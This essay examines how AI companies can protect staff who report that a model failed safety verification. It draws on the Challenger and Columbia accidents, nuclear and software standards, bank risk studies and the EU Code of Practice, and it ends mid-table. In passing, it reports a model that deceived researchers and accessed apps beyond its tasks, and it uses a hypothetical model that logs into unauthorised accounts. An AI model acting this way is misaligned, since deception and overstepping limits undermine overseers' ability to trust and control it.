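# Protecting Staff Who Report That an AI System Has Failed Verification

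## What a negative verification finding is and how pressure reaches it

Companies that develop AI models employ people to check, before release, whether a model meets the company's safety requirements. When a model fails, reporting it can delay a launch, cost money and embarrass the colleagues who built the model, and the people who must report it usually work for the same company. They need protection from pressure while they are testing and from punishment after they report. Aerospace, nuclear power and safety-critical software have faced this problem for decades, and much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from those fields.

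### Definitions

Verification means checking a product against its stated requirements. The *verification* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) follows the international quality standard ISO 9000 in requiring objective evidence that the product meets them. NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022) separates verification, which confirms that "you built it right", from validation, which confirms that "you built the right thing". The verification function is the people and teams who do this checking, as distinct from those who build or sell the system.

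A negative finding is a verifier's recorded conclusion that a system fails a requirement or has not been shown to meet it. Suppose a company requires its model to refuse to help with a biological weapon even under sustained attack. Testers who break the safeguards have shown that the model fails, but testers who break nothing after getting four days instead of the planned three weeks have not shown that it passes. The nuclear industry treats both results as problems to resolve. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Problem Identification and Resolution for New Nuclear Power Plants During Construction* (2009) defines a nonconformance as a deficiency that leaves quality "unacceptable or indeterminate". An indeterminate finding is much harder to defend in a meeting, because the verifier has no failure to point to and anyone who wants to proceed can ask for proof of harm.

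The release decision is whether to deploy a model outside the company or widely within it. Verifiers rarely make that decision. Their finding concerns the evidence, while the executive who decides may also weigh cost, competitors and promises to customers.

How far a verifier can resist those other interests depends on independence, which software engineers divide into three kinds:

- Technical independence: verifiers have not built what they check, and they choose their own methods, tools and tests.
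- Managerial independence: verifiers report to someone who is not responsible for the product's schedule or cost.
- Financial independence: the project under test cannot cut or divert the verifiers' budget.

The scheme appears in the National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* (1993), part of a review of the Space Shuttle's software, and in NASA's current standard. Both place the choice of what to test and how under managerial independence, so the line between the first two kinds of independence is not sharp. NASA adds that verifiers should be able to submit a finding to program management without first getting the developers' approval.

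### Who does the checking at an AI company

Capability evaluators measure whether a model can do dangerous things, such as carry out a cyberattack. Alignment evaluators look for deception or a tendency to go beyond instructions. Red teams attack the model as a hostile user would, and safeguards testers try the filters and refusals meant to stop such users. Internal auditors check whether the company followed its own procedures. Safety advisory groups read the results and advise the executives who decide. Titles vary between companies, and one person may do two of these jobs.

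In a hypothetical case, an alignment evaluator runs a new model through several hundred simulated office tasks. In a few of them, the model logs in to accounts it was not authorised to use, which violates a company requirement. The evaluator reads the transcripts to rule out a fault in the test, reruns the tasks with different prompts and writes up the result. A team lead condenses the write-up into one paragraph of a longer report. The safety advisory group reads the report and asks the developers for a response. The developers may retrain the model or argue that the test was unrealistic. The group then sends a recommendation to the executive who decides whether to release the model. The executive may see only one sentence about the accounts.

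OpenAI stopped the launch of its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026 over behaviour of roughly this kind. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises press reports that the model had tried to deceive the company's researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks during internal tests. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which was due in October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. Findings that never get past a team lead's draft don't make the news as a cancelled launch does, so it is hard to know how often this happens.

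The evaluator in the invented example is a verifier rather than a whistleblower. A verifier who reports a failure is delivering work the company asked for to the people it named, while a whistleblower goes outside the normal channels, for instance to a regulator or a journalist. Nuclear construction sites provide for both. The Nuclear Energy Institute describes the ordinary problem-reporting process as the primary route for workers and lists other routes, including an employee concerns program and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A verifier whose finding disappears can become a whistleblower by taking it to the regulator. But the two roles need different protection, because whistleblowing is exceptional, perhaps once in a career, while a verifier may have to deliver unwelcome results every month and keep working with the people who received them. The law also does not always protect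 a report made as part of someone's job.

### Four stages at which a "no" can be lost

1. Nobody reaches it. The verifiers lack the time, access or money to run the test that would have shown the problem.
2. Somebody softens it. The verifier, or an editor further along, turns "this fails" into "some concerns remain".
3. Somebody holds on to it. The verifier states the finding clearly, but a manager treats it as settled and does not pass it up.
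4. Somebody overrides it. A person with the authority to decide hears the finding and goes ahead anyway.

The causes differ and need different remedies. Protecting verifiers from dismissal won't get an unfunded test run, and a larger testing budget won't stop a manager from rewriting a verifier's summary. Lack of time is the most common cause, and it tends to arise when more checking is needed. The National Academies argued that checking should expand when software changes are large and deadlines critical, but observed that deadlines and tight budgets can push managers to cut it instead. Findings can also be softened without an order from management. The same study warned that verifiers inside the developing company face direct and indirect peer pressure that can affect the timely reporting of results. Overrides, unlike the other causes, can be legitimate, because verifiers make mistakes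 and somebody has to decide, and the person deciding at least knows what the verifier concluded.

Reprisal, such as a poor review, a transfer or a dismissal, comes after a finding is on record, so it cannot change that finding. It affects the next one, because colleagues notice what happened to the author. Somebody then softens the wording or chooses not to run a test, and nobody records either as retaliation.

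### The Challenger teleconference

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. The rubber O-rings that were supposed to seal a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters had let hot gas escape. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had recommended against launching. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) questioned the main participants, so we can trace how their recommendation was handled almost hour by hour.

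Thiokol answered to the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Lawrence Mulloy managed that project under Stanley Reinartz. Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, and Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters, were above them in the launch chain.

Part of the loss came earlier. From the tenth shuttle flight onward, more than half of the missions had shown erosion of the O-rings in the booster's field joints, or "blow-by", hot gas getting past a seal. Nobody analysed the trend, so nobody reported it as a finding. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's director of reliability and quality assurance, told the Rogers Commission that with the data properly assembled it "just jumps off the page at you". After severe erosion on a 1985 flight, NASA did place a formal launch constraint on the boosters, but Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row, and neither Aldrich nor Moore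 knew of the constraint or the waivers.

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers grew alarmed at a forecast of about 26°F (−3°C) for launch time. In a first call at 5:45 p.m., the company said it thought NASA should delay. Two managers on the call disagreed about whether this was a "no". Judson Lovingood, Reinartz's deputy, heard a recommendation to delay and urged Reinartz to alert Aldrich. Reinartz, who had the authority to pass the matter up, heard only questions that needed looking into. He later confirmed to the Commission that he had decided not to take it to Aldrich's level.

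The main teleconference began at 8:45 p.m. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, explained that cold rubber would respond more slowly and might not close the joint in time. The worst blow-by so far had come on the coldest flight, in January 1985, when the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C). Someone objected that a flight at 75°F had shown blow-by too. Boisjoly could not quantify the concern when asked. He and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, had been trying since October to get data on the rubber's resilience, but the evidence that would have settled the argument did not exist. The engineers had a negative finding of the "not shown" type, and Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, stated it plainly when he recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest O-ring temperature on any previous flight.

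George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was "appalled" at Thiokol's recommendation not to launch, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy rejected the reasoning and asked, in words he later only partly remembered, whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April. His objection had some substance, because no launch rule for joint temperature existed and Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it. But Hardy's refusal to go against Thiokol's advice meant that the recommendation would stop the launch for as long as Thiokol stood by it. If Thiokol changed its mind, NASA's managers could launch without overriding the contractor.

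Thiokol asked for five minutes off the call and took about thirty. Thompson walked up to the managers' end of the table and sketched the joint again. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot from the earlier flights. Both stopped when they saw they were not persuading the managers. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, said that a management decision was needed and, by Boisjoly's account, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, Lund among them, then made the decision without the engineers, so the override took place inside the contractor. Lund explained the reversal to the Commission by saying that Thiokol normally had to show that it was ready to fly, but that evening it found itself trying to prove that the motor would not work, "and we were unable to do that".

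Around 11 p.m. Joseph Kilminster, Thiokol's manager for the boosters, came back on the line and read out a recommendation to launch. He said that temperature was still a concern but the data were inconclusive. The recommendation no longer included the 53-degree limit. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly testified that no one had polled him. He also said that he accepted management's right to take an engineer's input and then decide, which is how someone doing an assigned job, rather than a whistleblower, would see it.

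Managers then passed on little of the finding. Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich around 11:30 p.m. about the ships waiting to recover the boosters, and did not mention the O-rings. At about 5 a.m. they told William Lucas, Marshall's director, that some people at Thiokol had raised a concern about the weather and that the engineers had resolved it. Lucas, who was outside the launch chain, told nobody further up. Aldrich, Moore, the launch director and the director of the Kennedy Space Center testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

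The witnesses disagreed about the pressure. Hardy described a full professional discussion in which anyone could speak, Mulloy denied having told Thiokol to reconsider, and Mason said the NASA remarks had made little difference to him. The Commission still concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging, against the views of its engineers, to accommodate a major customer. That judgement of motive relies on the memories of people with a great deal at stake. The evidence about who was and wasn't told is much stronger, and it led the Commission to think it highly unlikely that the top officials would have launched had they known all the facts.

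A separate warning that morning failed because of its wording. Rockwell International, the contractor for the shuttle orbiter, worried that ice on the launch pad might strike the vehicle. Rocco Petrone, who ran the division, told two vice presidents at the Kennedy Space Center to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought it unsafe to launch. One of them, by his own account, told the 9 a.m. meeting that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich took this to mean a small, unquantifiable extra risk. NASA's director of shuttle engineering said it had not sounded like Rockwell's usual "no-go". The Commission found the recommendation ambiguous. It also faulted NASA for launching without knowing what effect the ice would have, although the ice did not cause the accident.

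Nobody thought to invite a safety, reliability or quality engineer to the teleconference, and none was on the team that managed the countdown. After many hours of testimony, the Rogers Commission was surprised to realise that no witness had mentioned safety staff. NASA's chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. The "no" had therefore come from the engineers of the company that built the boosters, who had to send it through managers responsible for the flight schedule. In 2003, after the loss of the shuttle Columbia, the accident board (CAIB) found that shuttle safety staff frequently accepted critical risks without supporting analysis.

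## Who the verification function reports to

A verifier's manager assigns the work, agrees how long it may take, writes the annual appraisal and chooses which results go into the papers that senior executives read. If that manager has also promised a launch date, schedule pressure can affect a finding through any of these ordinary decisions, without anyone giving an improper order. The manager can move an awkward test to the end of the queue, ask for one more rerun, or leave the result out of a crowded summary. The verifier has a reason not to object, because the same manager writes the appraisal.

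How much managerial independence verifiers have depends on where in the organisation the company puts them.

### Three placements

In the invented example, an evaluator found a model logging in to accounts it was not authorised to use. Suppose first that the evaluator works inside the product group. The evaluator then sees design changes as they happen, and the developers may fix the fault the same week. But the finding has to be reported upward by the head of the product group, whose launch it would delay.

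Many companies would put the evaluator under the head of research instead. The product manager then no longer writes the evaluator's appraisal, but the head of research usually wants the model released too, because a launch shows off the group's work and frees people and computing power for the next model. Pressure from the head of research tends to take the form of scientific doubts about the test. Some of those doubts will be justified, and the evaluator can't easily tell which.

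The remaining option is an executive with no launch goals, such as a chief risk officer, who has direct access to the board of directors. This executive still works for a chief executive who answers for every launch, so direct access has to include being able to present findings to the directors, and to meet them alone, without the chief executive's permission. The drawback is that evaluators in a separate department are further from the work and may hear about a design change late, or never.

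A company can also appear to have the last arrangement when it actually has the first. The loss of the space shuttle Columbia showed that this was true of NASA.

### Columbia

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after Columbia lifted off, a large piece of insulating foam broke away from the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. The shuttle broke up on re-entry on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reconstructs the 16 days in between from emails, console logs and meeting transcripts.

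Engineers who review launch film noticed the strike on the second day. No camera had a clear view of the damage, but the military could photograph the wing in orbit. The engineers' chairman, Bob Page, made the first of three requests for pictures to Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at the Kennedy Space Center.

Engineers from NASA, Boeing and the contractor United Space Alliance formed a Debris Assessment Team to estimate the damage. They used Crater, a formula that earlier engineers had checked against debris of up to three cubic inches. The foam was about 400 times larger. Crater predicted damage deeper than the heat-resistant tiles were thick, but the team discounted the result because the formula normally overstated damage. The engineers needed to know exactly where the foam had hit. On 21 January a United Space Alliance manager called Lambert Austin, the head of shuttle systems integration,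 about pictures. The same day Rodney Rocha, the team's NASA co-chair, emailed a manager in his own engineering directorate to ask whether NASA could "petition (beg)" for outside help.

Rocha's request went up the wrong chain of command. Nobody in the shuttle programme had taken charge of the team, so its members used the chain they knew, which was outside the programme. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that, as a result, shuttle managers saw the request as "a non-critical engineering desire rather than a critical operational need".

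Austin called the Defense Department the same day to ask what getting pictures would involve. On the morning of 22 January, Hale also called and asked the military to start planning. Austin told Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team that ran the flight, about both calls. According to the Board, Ham asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for pictures. None of them did, and Ham did not ask the Debris Assessment Team. NASA withdrew its request within 90 minutes. Ham later told reporters that no formal request for pictures had ever reached her (Harwood, 2003, *Ham overcome by emotion when describing anguish*). That is compatible with the Board's account, in which engineers sent their requests through other channels and Ham stopped the effort without finding out who needed the pictures.

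Ham also had a stake in the schedule. She was due to help manage the launch of the next shuttle mission, planned for about a month later. If foam counted as an unresolved danger, NASA's rules would have delayed that mission, and perhaps a space station launch that headquarters wanted on 19 February 2004. The day before the cancellation, she had written that the rationale for flying after an earlier foam loss "was lousy then and still is". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board took this as a sign that her attention had moved from the flight in progress to the next one, but said only that the schedule may have subtly influenced managers.

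The engineers now heard that they needed a "mandatory" reason for pictures, but they could not give one without the pictures. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)" but never sent it, and later explained he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. On 24 January a manager summarised the team's analysis for Ham's meeting in a few spoken sentences, and the official minutes left the subject out.

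The team had concluded that its analysis did not show a danger to the flight, and Rocha accepted the last piece of that analysis on 26 January, so the managers had not overruled a clear "no". The engineers had large uncertainty and a way to reduce it, but they lost the argument for using it. Ham had also said that nothing could be done about any damage. In a later study for the Board, NASA judged that sending the shuttle Atlantis to rescue the crew would have been difficult but feasible.

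### Safety staff who worked for the programme

Safety staff, who were absent from the Challenger teleconference, this time attended the meetings of the Debris Assessment Team and the Mission Management Team, but hardly spoke. Mike Card, a safety manager at NASA headquarters, raised the question of pictures with two colleagues. One, a safety manager at the Johnson Space Center, had heard that the strike was within past experience. The other, Bryan O'Connor, NASA's most senior safety official, deferred to the shuttle's managers. A week later Card and the head of space flight discussed an offer of help from the Defense Department. The head of space flight accepted it only on condition that it did not interfere with the mission, and nobody took the pictures.

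After the Challenger accident, the Rogers Commission recommended a safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's Administrator and have direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office in 1986 but did not give it that authority. Headquarters wrote safety policy, while the safety staff who dealt with the shuttle every day depended on the shuttle programme, including for their funding.

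The chief of the Space Shuttle Division at the Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters on safety at the same time. He also ran the safety review before each launch on headquarters' behalf, which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board said required him to give "an independent assessment of his own activities". The shuttle's formal reporting line to the Administrator's safety office therefore ran through someone who also worked for the programme.

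The Board did not accuse safety staff of cowardice. It described people who could either rubber-stamp the programme's analyses or try to win an argument against colleagues who nearly always had more information and better tools. Its recommendations changed both the reporting line and the job:

- R7.5-1 called for an independent Technical Engineering Authority. This body would set the shuttle's technical standards, be the only one able to grant waivers from them, decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.
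- R7.5-2 gave the headquarters safety office direct line authority over everyone in the shuttle's safety organisation, with resources of its own.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board looked for evidence in organisations that already worked this way. The US Navy's reactor programme, which keeps technical authority separate from the managers responsible for cost and schedule, had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit company that independently verifies the Air Force's rockets before launch, reported a failure probability of 2.9 per cent, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial launches. These comparisons are suggestive at best, because the Board chose organisations with good records, the rockets and customers differed, and the failure rates came from a briefing at an Aerospace Corporation forum.

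### NASA's technical authority

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board required NASA to produce a detailed plan for these changes before the next launch, but not to complete them by then. NASA opened an Engineering and Safety Center in 2003 to carry out independent tests and analyses. It then made its chief engineer the Independent Technical Authority, who could issue "warrants" to individual engineers. Each warrant holder controlled standards and waivers in one technical field and reported to the chief engineer instead of the shuttle programme.

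In *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005), seven members of the group that monitored NASA's return to flight criticized the agency for still picking launch dates before it knew how much work remained. They listed 15 successive dates for the first flight after Columbia. Staff told them more than once that they would have chosen different technical solutions had they known the shuttles would be grounded for two years. NASA had encouraged everyone to speak up, and these members thought that "more people were talking, but not many more were listening".

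In one of their examples, the new centre's director, Ralph Roe, formally asked for a pause so that his staff could evaluate a set of new computer models of debris damage. Managers ignored the request, although the centre did carry out limited reviews later. In January 2003, Roe had been in charge of shuttle vehicle engineering, and was one of three managers whose view that pictures were unnecessary went into the mission log. Colleagues acted on what he said as a programme manager, but his formal request as head of an independent body got no answer.

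Crippen and colleagues were writing with hindsight, and on matters outside the group's formal remit, about a system still in transition, which NASA soon changed. From 2006, under the Administrator Michael Griffin, the agency dropped the personal warrants and ran technical authority through its field centres. NASA now has separate authorities for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health and medical matters. Each runs from the Administrator through a senior official at headquarters and the centre directors to the engineers and safety officers assigned to a project. These people work beside the project team, but the project manager does not appraise them or pay for them. If they and the project manager cannot agree, the dispute goes to higher management under NASA's dissent procedure.

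This arrangement is looser than the single body the Board proposed. A centre director is not responsible for any launch date but does want programmes that keep the centre's staff employed, so it is too strong to say the arrangement has "no connection" to schedule and cost. Its advantage is that the people who hold the authority know the hardware.

### Nuclear rules on reporting lines

US nuclear regulation has dealt with the same problem since 1970. *Appendix B to Part 50* sets out the quality assurance duties of companies licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Criterion I, on organisation, requires companies to put in writing who is responsible for what. The people who check the work must have enough authority and organisational freedom to identify problems, start or recommend solutions, and verify that those solutions have been carried out. They must report at a level of management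 that gives them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". Whoever is responsible for quality assurance at a site must also have direct access to the managers they need.

Criterion I allows any organisational structure that gives verifiers the required freedom, because a small supplier and a large construction site can't be organised alike. Inspectors therefore have to judge how much independence is "sufficient", which is easiest to do after something has gone wrong.

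A rule that gives verifiers a route to senior management also doesn't make those managers competent. In the 1980s, at the request of Congress, the NRC studied the causes of serious quality failures in nuclear construction. The NRC's *Regulations, Standard Review Plan, SECY Paper, and NUREG-1055 Regarding Quality Assurance* gives the main conclusion, that the root cause was the failure or inability of some utilities' managers to control their projects. Those projects were subject to Appendix B.

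Criterion I may soon matter less. On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed a broad revision of its reactor rules. *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes a proposed "streamlined" quality assurance appendix that companies could use instead of Appendix B. Its criteria would be performance-based, their strictness would vary with the importance of the equipment, and the NRC would stop overseeing suppliers where it thought that appropriate. Comments closed on 31 August. In late August Appendix B was still in force, and its introduction now also covered applicants under Part 53, a newer set of licensing rules. The proposal would not remove Criterion I, but if the NRC adopts it, a company that chose the new appendix would have to give its verifiers only as much independence as the final wording required.

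In the United Kingdom, inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation use an assessment guide on challenge culture and internal regulation, NS-TAST-GD-080, to judge whether a nuclear site can challenge its own decisions. They look for an internal regulator, a group of employees who inspect and question operations much as an outside regulator would. These employees should be separate from the managers who run the plant and able to reach the board. Those managers remain responsible for the plant's safety. The British guide places more emphasis than Criterion I on whether people in the company welcome challenge. This is harder to inspect than a reporting line and, judging by Roe's experience, at least as important.

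### The three lines model

Banks and other large companies commonly divide these roles according to the three lines model, whose current version the Institute of Internal Auditors published in 2020. The people who make and sell the product form the first line and manage its risks as part of their job. The second line consists of risk and compliance specialists, who advise, monitor and challenge the business. The third consists of internal auditors, who check whether the whole arrangement works and report to the board, independently of management.

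In *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023), Jonas Schuett proposes the model for AI companies, arguing that it would help them find risks that nobody is covering and give the board a better view of what management is doing. Research and product teams would own the risks, and risk and compliance teams would support and challenge those teams. His later paper, *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024), argues for auditors who report directly to the board. These auditors could find risk practices that do not work, give directors a more accurate picture and act as a contact point for whistleblowers. Schuett presents internal audit as an obvious first step that may not be enough.

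Internal auditors would seldom discover for themselves that a model logs in to other people's accounts. They would more likely find that an evaluator had already reported it and that nobody had passed the report on. The evaluators' place in this structure is less clear. Those who test a model for the team that trains it belong with the builders, however independent they feel. Those who repeat or challenge the tests for a risk officer belong with the risk staff, even if the company calls both groups its "safety team".

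### Evidence from banks

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012), studied how 372 US banks performed in the crisis of 2007–2008, measured by stock returns and return on equity. They had data on risk officers for some of the banks. Among these, banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better, or at least less badly, than those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. More familiar measures of good governance, such as board independence, mostly made no difference or went with worse results.

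Ellul and Yerramilli, in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), built an index of how strong and independent the risk function was at more than 70 large US bank holding companies. The index covered whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was a senior executive, how their pay compared with the chief executive's, and how active and experienced the board's risk committee was. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year also went with a lower risk of extreme losses in the next.

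Neither study shows that changing the reporting line would change the result. Banks choose their own structures, so a cautious board may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid risky loans, in which case the caution explains both. Ellul and Yerramilli reduced this problem by comparing each year's risk with the previous year's index and by allowing for other differences between banks, but they could not assign risk officers at random. Their index also mixes pay, rank and committee work, so it can't isolate the effect of whom the officer reports to. Bank losses show up in accounts and share prices within a few years, while an AI developer may release many badly tested models before anything goes wrong. The studies are a reason to prefer a direct line to the board when the drawbacks are modest, but they can't be used to estimate how much safer an AI company would be with one.

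### Commitment 8 of the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) brings much of this structure into AI regulation. The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Its chapter on safety and security deals with systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. Under Commitment 8, a company must allocate four responsibilities for these risks:

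- Oversight goes to a committee of the board, or to another suitable independent body.
- Ownership goes to the executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product.
- Support and monitoring go to at least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development.
- Assurance goes to someone such as a head of internal audit, who tells the board or an equivalent body whether the arrangements are adequate.

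A company that makes these assignments can presume that it has met this part of the Code, though it may comply another way. The commitment also calls for adequate resources and a healthy risk culture.

The rule on monitoring comes closest to requiring that testers report to an executive without launch goals. But it applies to the executive and does not require the company to move its testers. A developer could appoint a chief risk officer with no product duties and leave every evaluator under the head of research, who would still set their tasks and write their appraisals. The risk officer would then monitor results that someone with launch goals had already filtered.

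### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophic harm and designed ways to contain the risk. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed an August 2026 Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and assigned its work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the team since February, moved to work on AI systems that improve themselves.

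An OpenAI spokesperson told TNW on 18 August, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and added that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. The two accounts partly agree, since OpenAI did not dispute that different leaders now handle different risks.

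For testers, it matters more who appraises them and whether that person has launch goals. If the leaders answer to Jain for both their appraisals and their results, they may be no worse off than before. The denial did not cover who Jain reports to. TNW also reported that OpenAI had moved safety back into research in July. That would resemble the placement under a head of research, although OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that reviews evidence before a release.

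OpenAI's later actions count somewhat in its favour. In early August it slowed work on a model after finding that the model's cyber abilities had reached a level OpenAI classed as critical, and in September it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Negative findings could evidently still stop a launch. But both were serious failures that would have been hard to ignore, and an organisation's weakness is more likely to show when a finding is ambiguous and arrives a week before release.

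### What separation costs

Some people would defend the arrangement that the Financial Times described. TNW gives the argument that a central risk team can become a place where colleagues file warnings instead of acting on them, and that its members are further from the models than the engineers who build them. Moving the risk analysis into those engineers' teams puts it beside the people who can fix the problem. A related worry is that once a company has a safety department, everyone else may stop thinking of safety as part of their job.

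The Columbia accident supports both this objection and the case for independence. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's system safety engineering was separate from mainstream engineering and too weak to affect the shuttle's design. Separation thus left the shuttle's safety staff knowing less about the hardware than the people they were supposed to challenge, and it did not protect them, because they still depended on the programme for their livelihood.

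The loss of knowledge is likely to be worse in AI. An evaluator who does not know how developers trained a model may not think to look for the behaviour that the training encouraged, and training methods change too quickly for anyone to keep up by reading finished documents. If only a handful of people at a company can run a difficult test, the company can't easily split them between two departments.

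Where people sit and whom they report to are separate choices. An evaluator can work with the developers every day while someone else assigns their tasks and writes their appraisal, as NASA's technical authorities now do. This keeps most of the knowledge evaluators gain from working alongside developers, but it does not remove the social pressure to avoid disappointing nearby colleagues. The Board warned that quality staff at the Kennedy Space Center, who were part of the organisation that prepared shuttles for flight, could become too "familiar" with the work they oversaw. Both the staff's location and their reporting line had changed, so the case can't show which change caused the problem.

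The builders should remain responsible for the risk. The EU Code does this by naming the heads of research and product as the risk's owners. The Navy's reactor programme went further and made the engineers who own the technical requirements responsible for safety, rather than a separate safety office. The risk officer or internal regulator then has someone to challenge, and a head of product can't answer a bad result by saying that safety belongs to another department.

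The Navy programme also regularly rotated key headquarters staff into field positions so that they stayed familiar with the work. An AI developer could similarly rotate evaluators through its research teams. It would have to be careful about who decides where they go next, because an evaluator who hopes to join a product team next has a reason not to upset that team's manager.

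## Who controls its methods, money, access and time

In 1993 the National Academies pointed out that the safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center reported to the centre's director but got part of the money for its software checks from the Shuttle programme. The programme also influenced what outside companies checked in the Shuttle's software. One of them, Intermetrics, concentrated on the software for ascent and descent and looked at other parts only occasionally, after the programme had identified them as a pressing issue. A serious error elsewhere could have gone undetected without anyone hiding a finding, because nobody had asked Intermetrics to look for it.

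Verifiers who report to the right person can still fail to reach a negative verdict, because someone else may choose their tests, control the testing budget, decide what they can see of the product, or set their deadline.

### Five forms of verification team

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) publishes a widely used verification standard, IEEE 1012. An annex to the 2004 edition (IEEE, 2005) describes five common forms of verification team and grades the technical, managerial and financial independence of each as rigorous, conditional or minimal.

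| Form | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation, usually another company | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate team that reports to the main contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation that works side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
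| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably not those who built the product | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, who mainly check that colleagues follow procedures | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

The classical form slows feedback to developers. The US Air Force told the National Academies that findings took longer to reach developers when its verifiers were further from the daily work. IEEE's remedy is a close working relationship between the two organisations, and it reserves the classical form mainly for software whose failure could kill people, end a mission or cause great social or financial loss.

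In the modified form, a customer hires one main contractor to manage the whole development, including the verification. The verifiers then report to a company that is building at least part of what they check. IEEE still rates their financial independence as rigorous because they have a separate budget. The National Academies judged the same arrangement less favorably because the main contractor directs and funds both the verifiers and the developers. A separate budget protects verifiers only if the contractor can't cut it during the project.

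Integrated teams keep their own management and money but give up some independence from the developers. They review unfinished work and comment during the developers' own inspections. This gets errors fixed early but may also lead the teams to share the developers' assumptions about the design.

An internal team knows the product well, but if it uses the same tools as the developers, a faulty tool can hide the same error from both groups. The developers also control the budget and can move verification money to their own problems when they fall behind. An embedded team is even less independent. Nobody asks it to run independent tests or question the design, and its members sit in the developers' reviews and follow the same checklists.

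IEEE (2025) lists a newer edition of the standard, published in August 2025, which covers hardware and whole systems as well as software.

### More independence where failure does more harm

Few companies could afford to have a second organisation check every piece of software they write. Safety standards therefore require more independence as the possible harm grows, but they define independence differently.

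Makers of aircraft software follow a guidance document called DO-178C. It sorts software into five levels, from A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Each level has a list of objectives, and the developer must meet some of them "with independence". Ansys' *What is DO-178C* explains this as verification by someone who did not produce the item. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools to the aviation industry, gives these counts:

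| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Other published tables give 30, 18, 5 and 2 for the last column, three fewer at each level from A to D. In either version, the number of objectives requiring independence falls much faster than the total. Level B has almost as many objectives as level A, but far fewer of them need a second person.

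That second person can be a close colleague. According to LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a white paper from another maker of testing tools, DO-178C requires neither a different company nor a different reporting structure. A suitably approved software tool can replace the second person. Programmers may write the tests for their own code's broader requirements, but not for its detailed ones. Two programmers with the same manager could check each other's work and satisfy most of these rules. This is a good defence against one person's misunderstanding ending up in both the code and the test, but it does little about a manager who pressures both programmers to meet a deadline. Quality assurance staff, by contrast, must have the authority to make sure that faults are corrected.

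IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, such as the equipment that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. It assigns each system a safety integrity level from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. IEC (1997), an early text of the standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, sets the minimum independence of the people who assess such a system:

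| Assessor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent person | Minimum | Minimum in easier cases | Not enough | Not enough |
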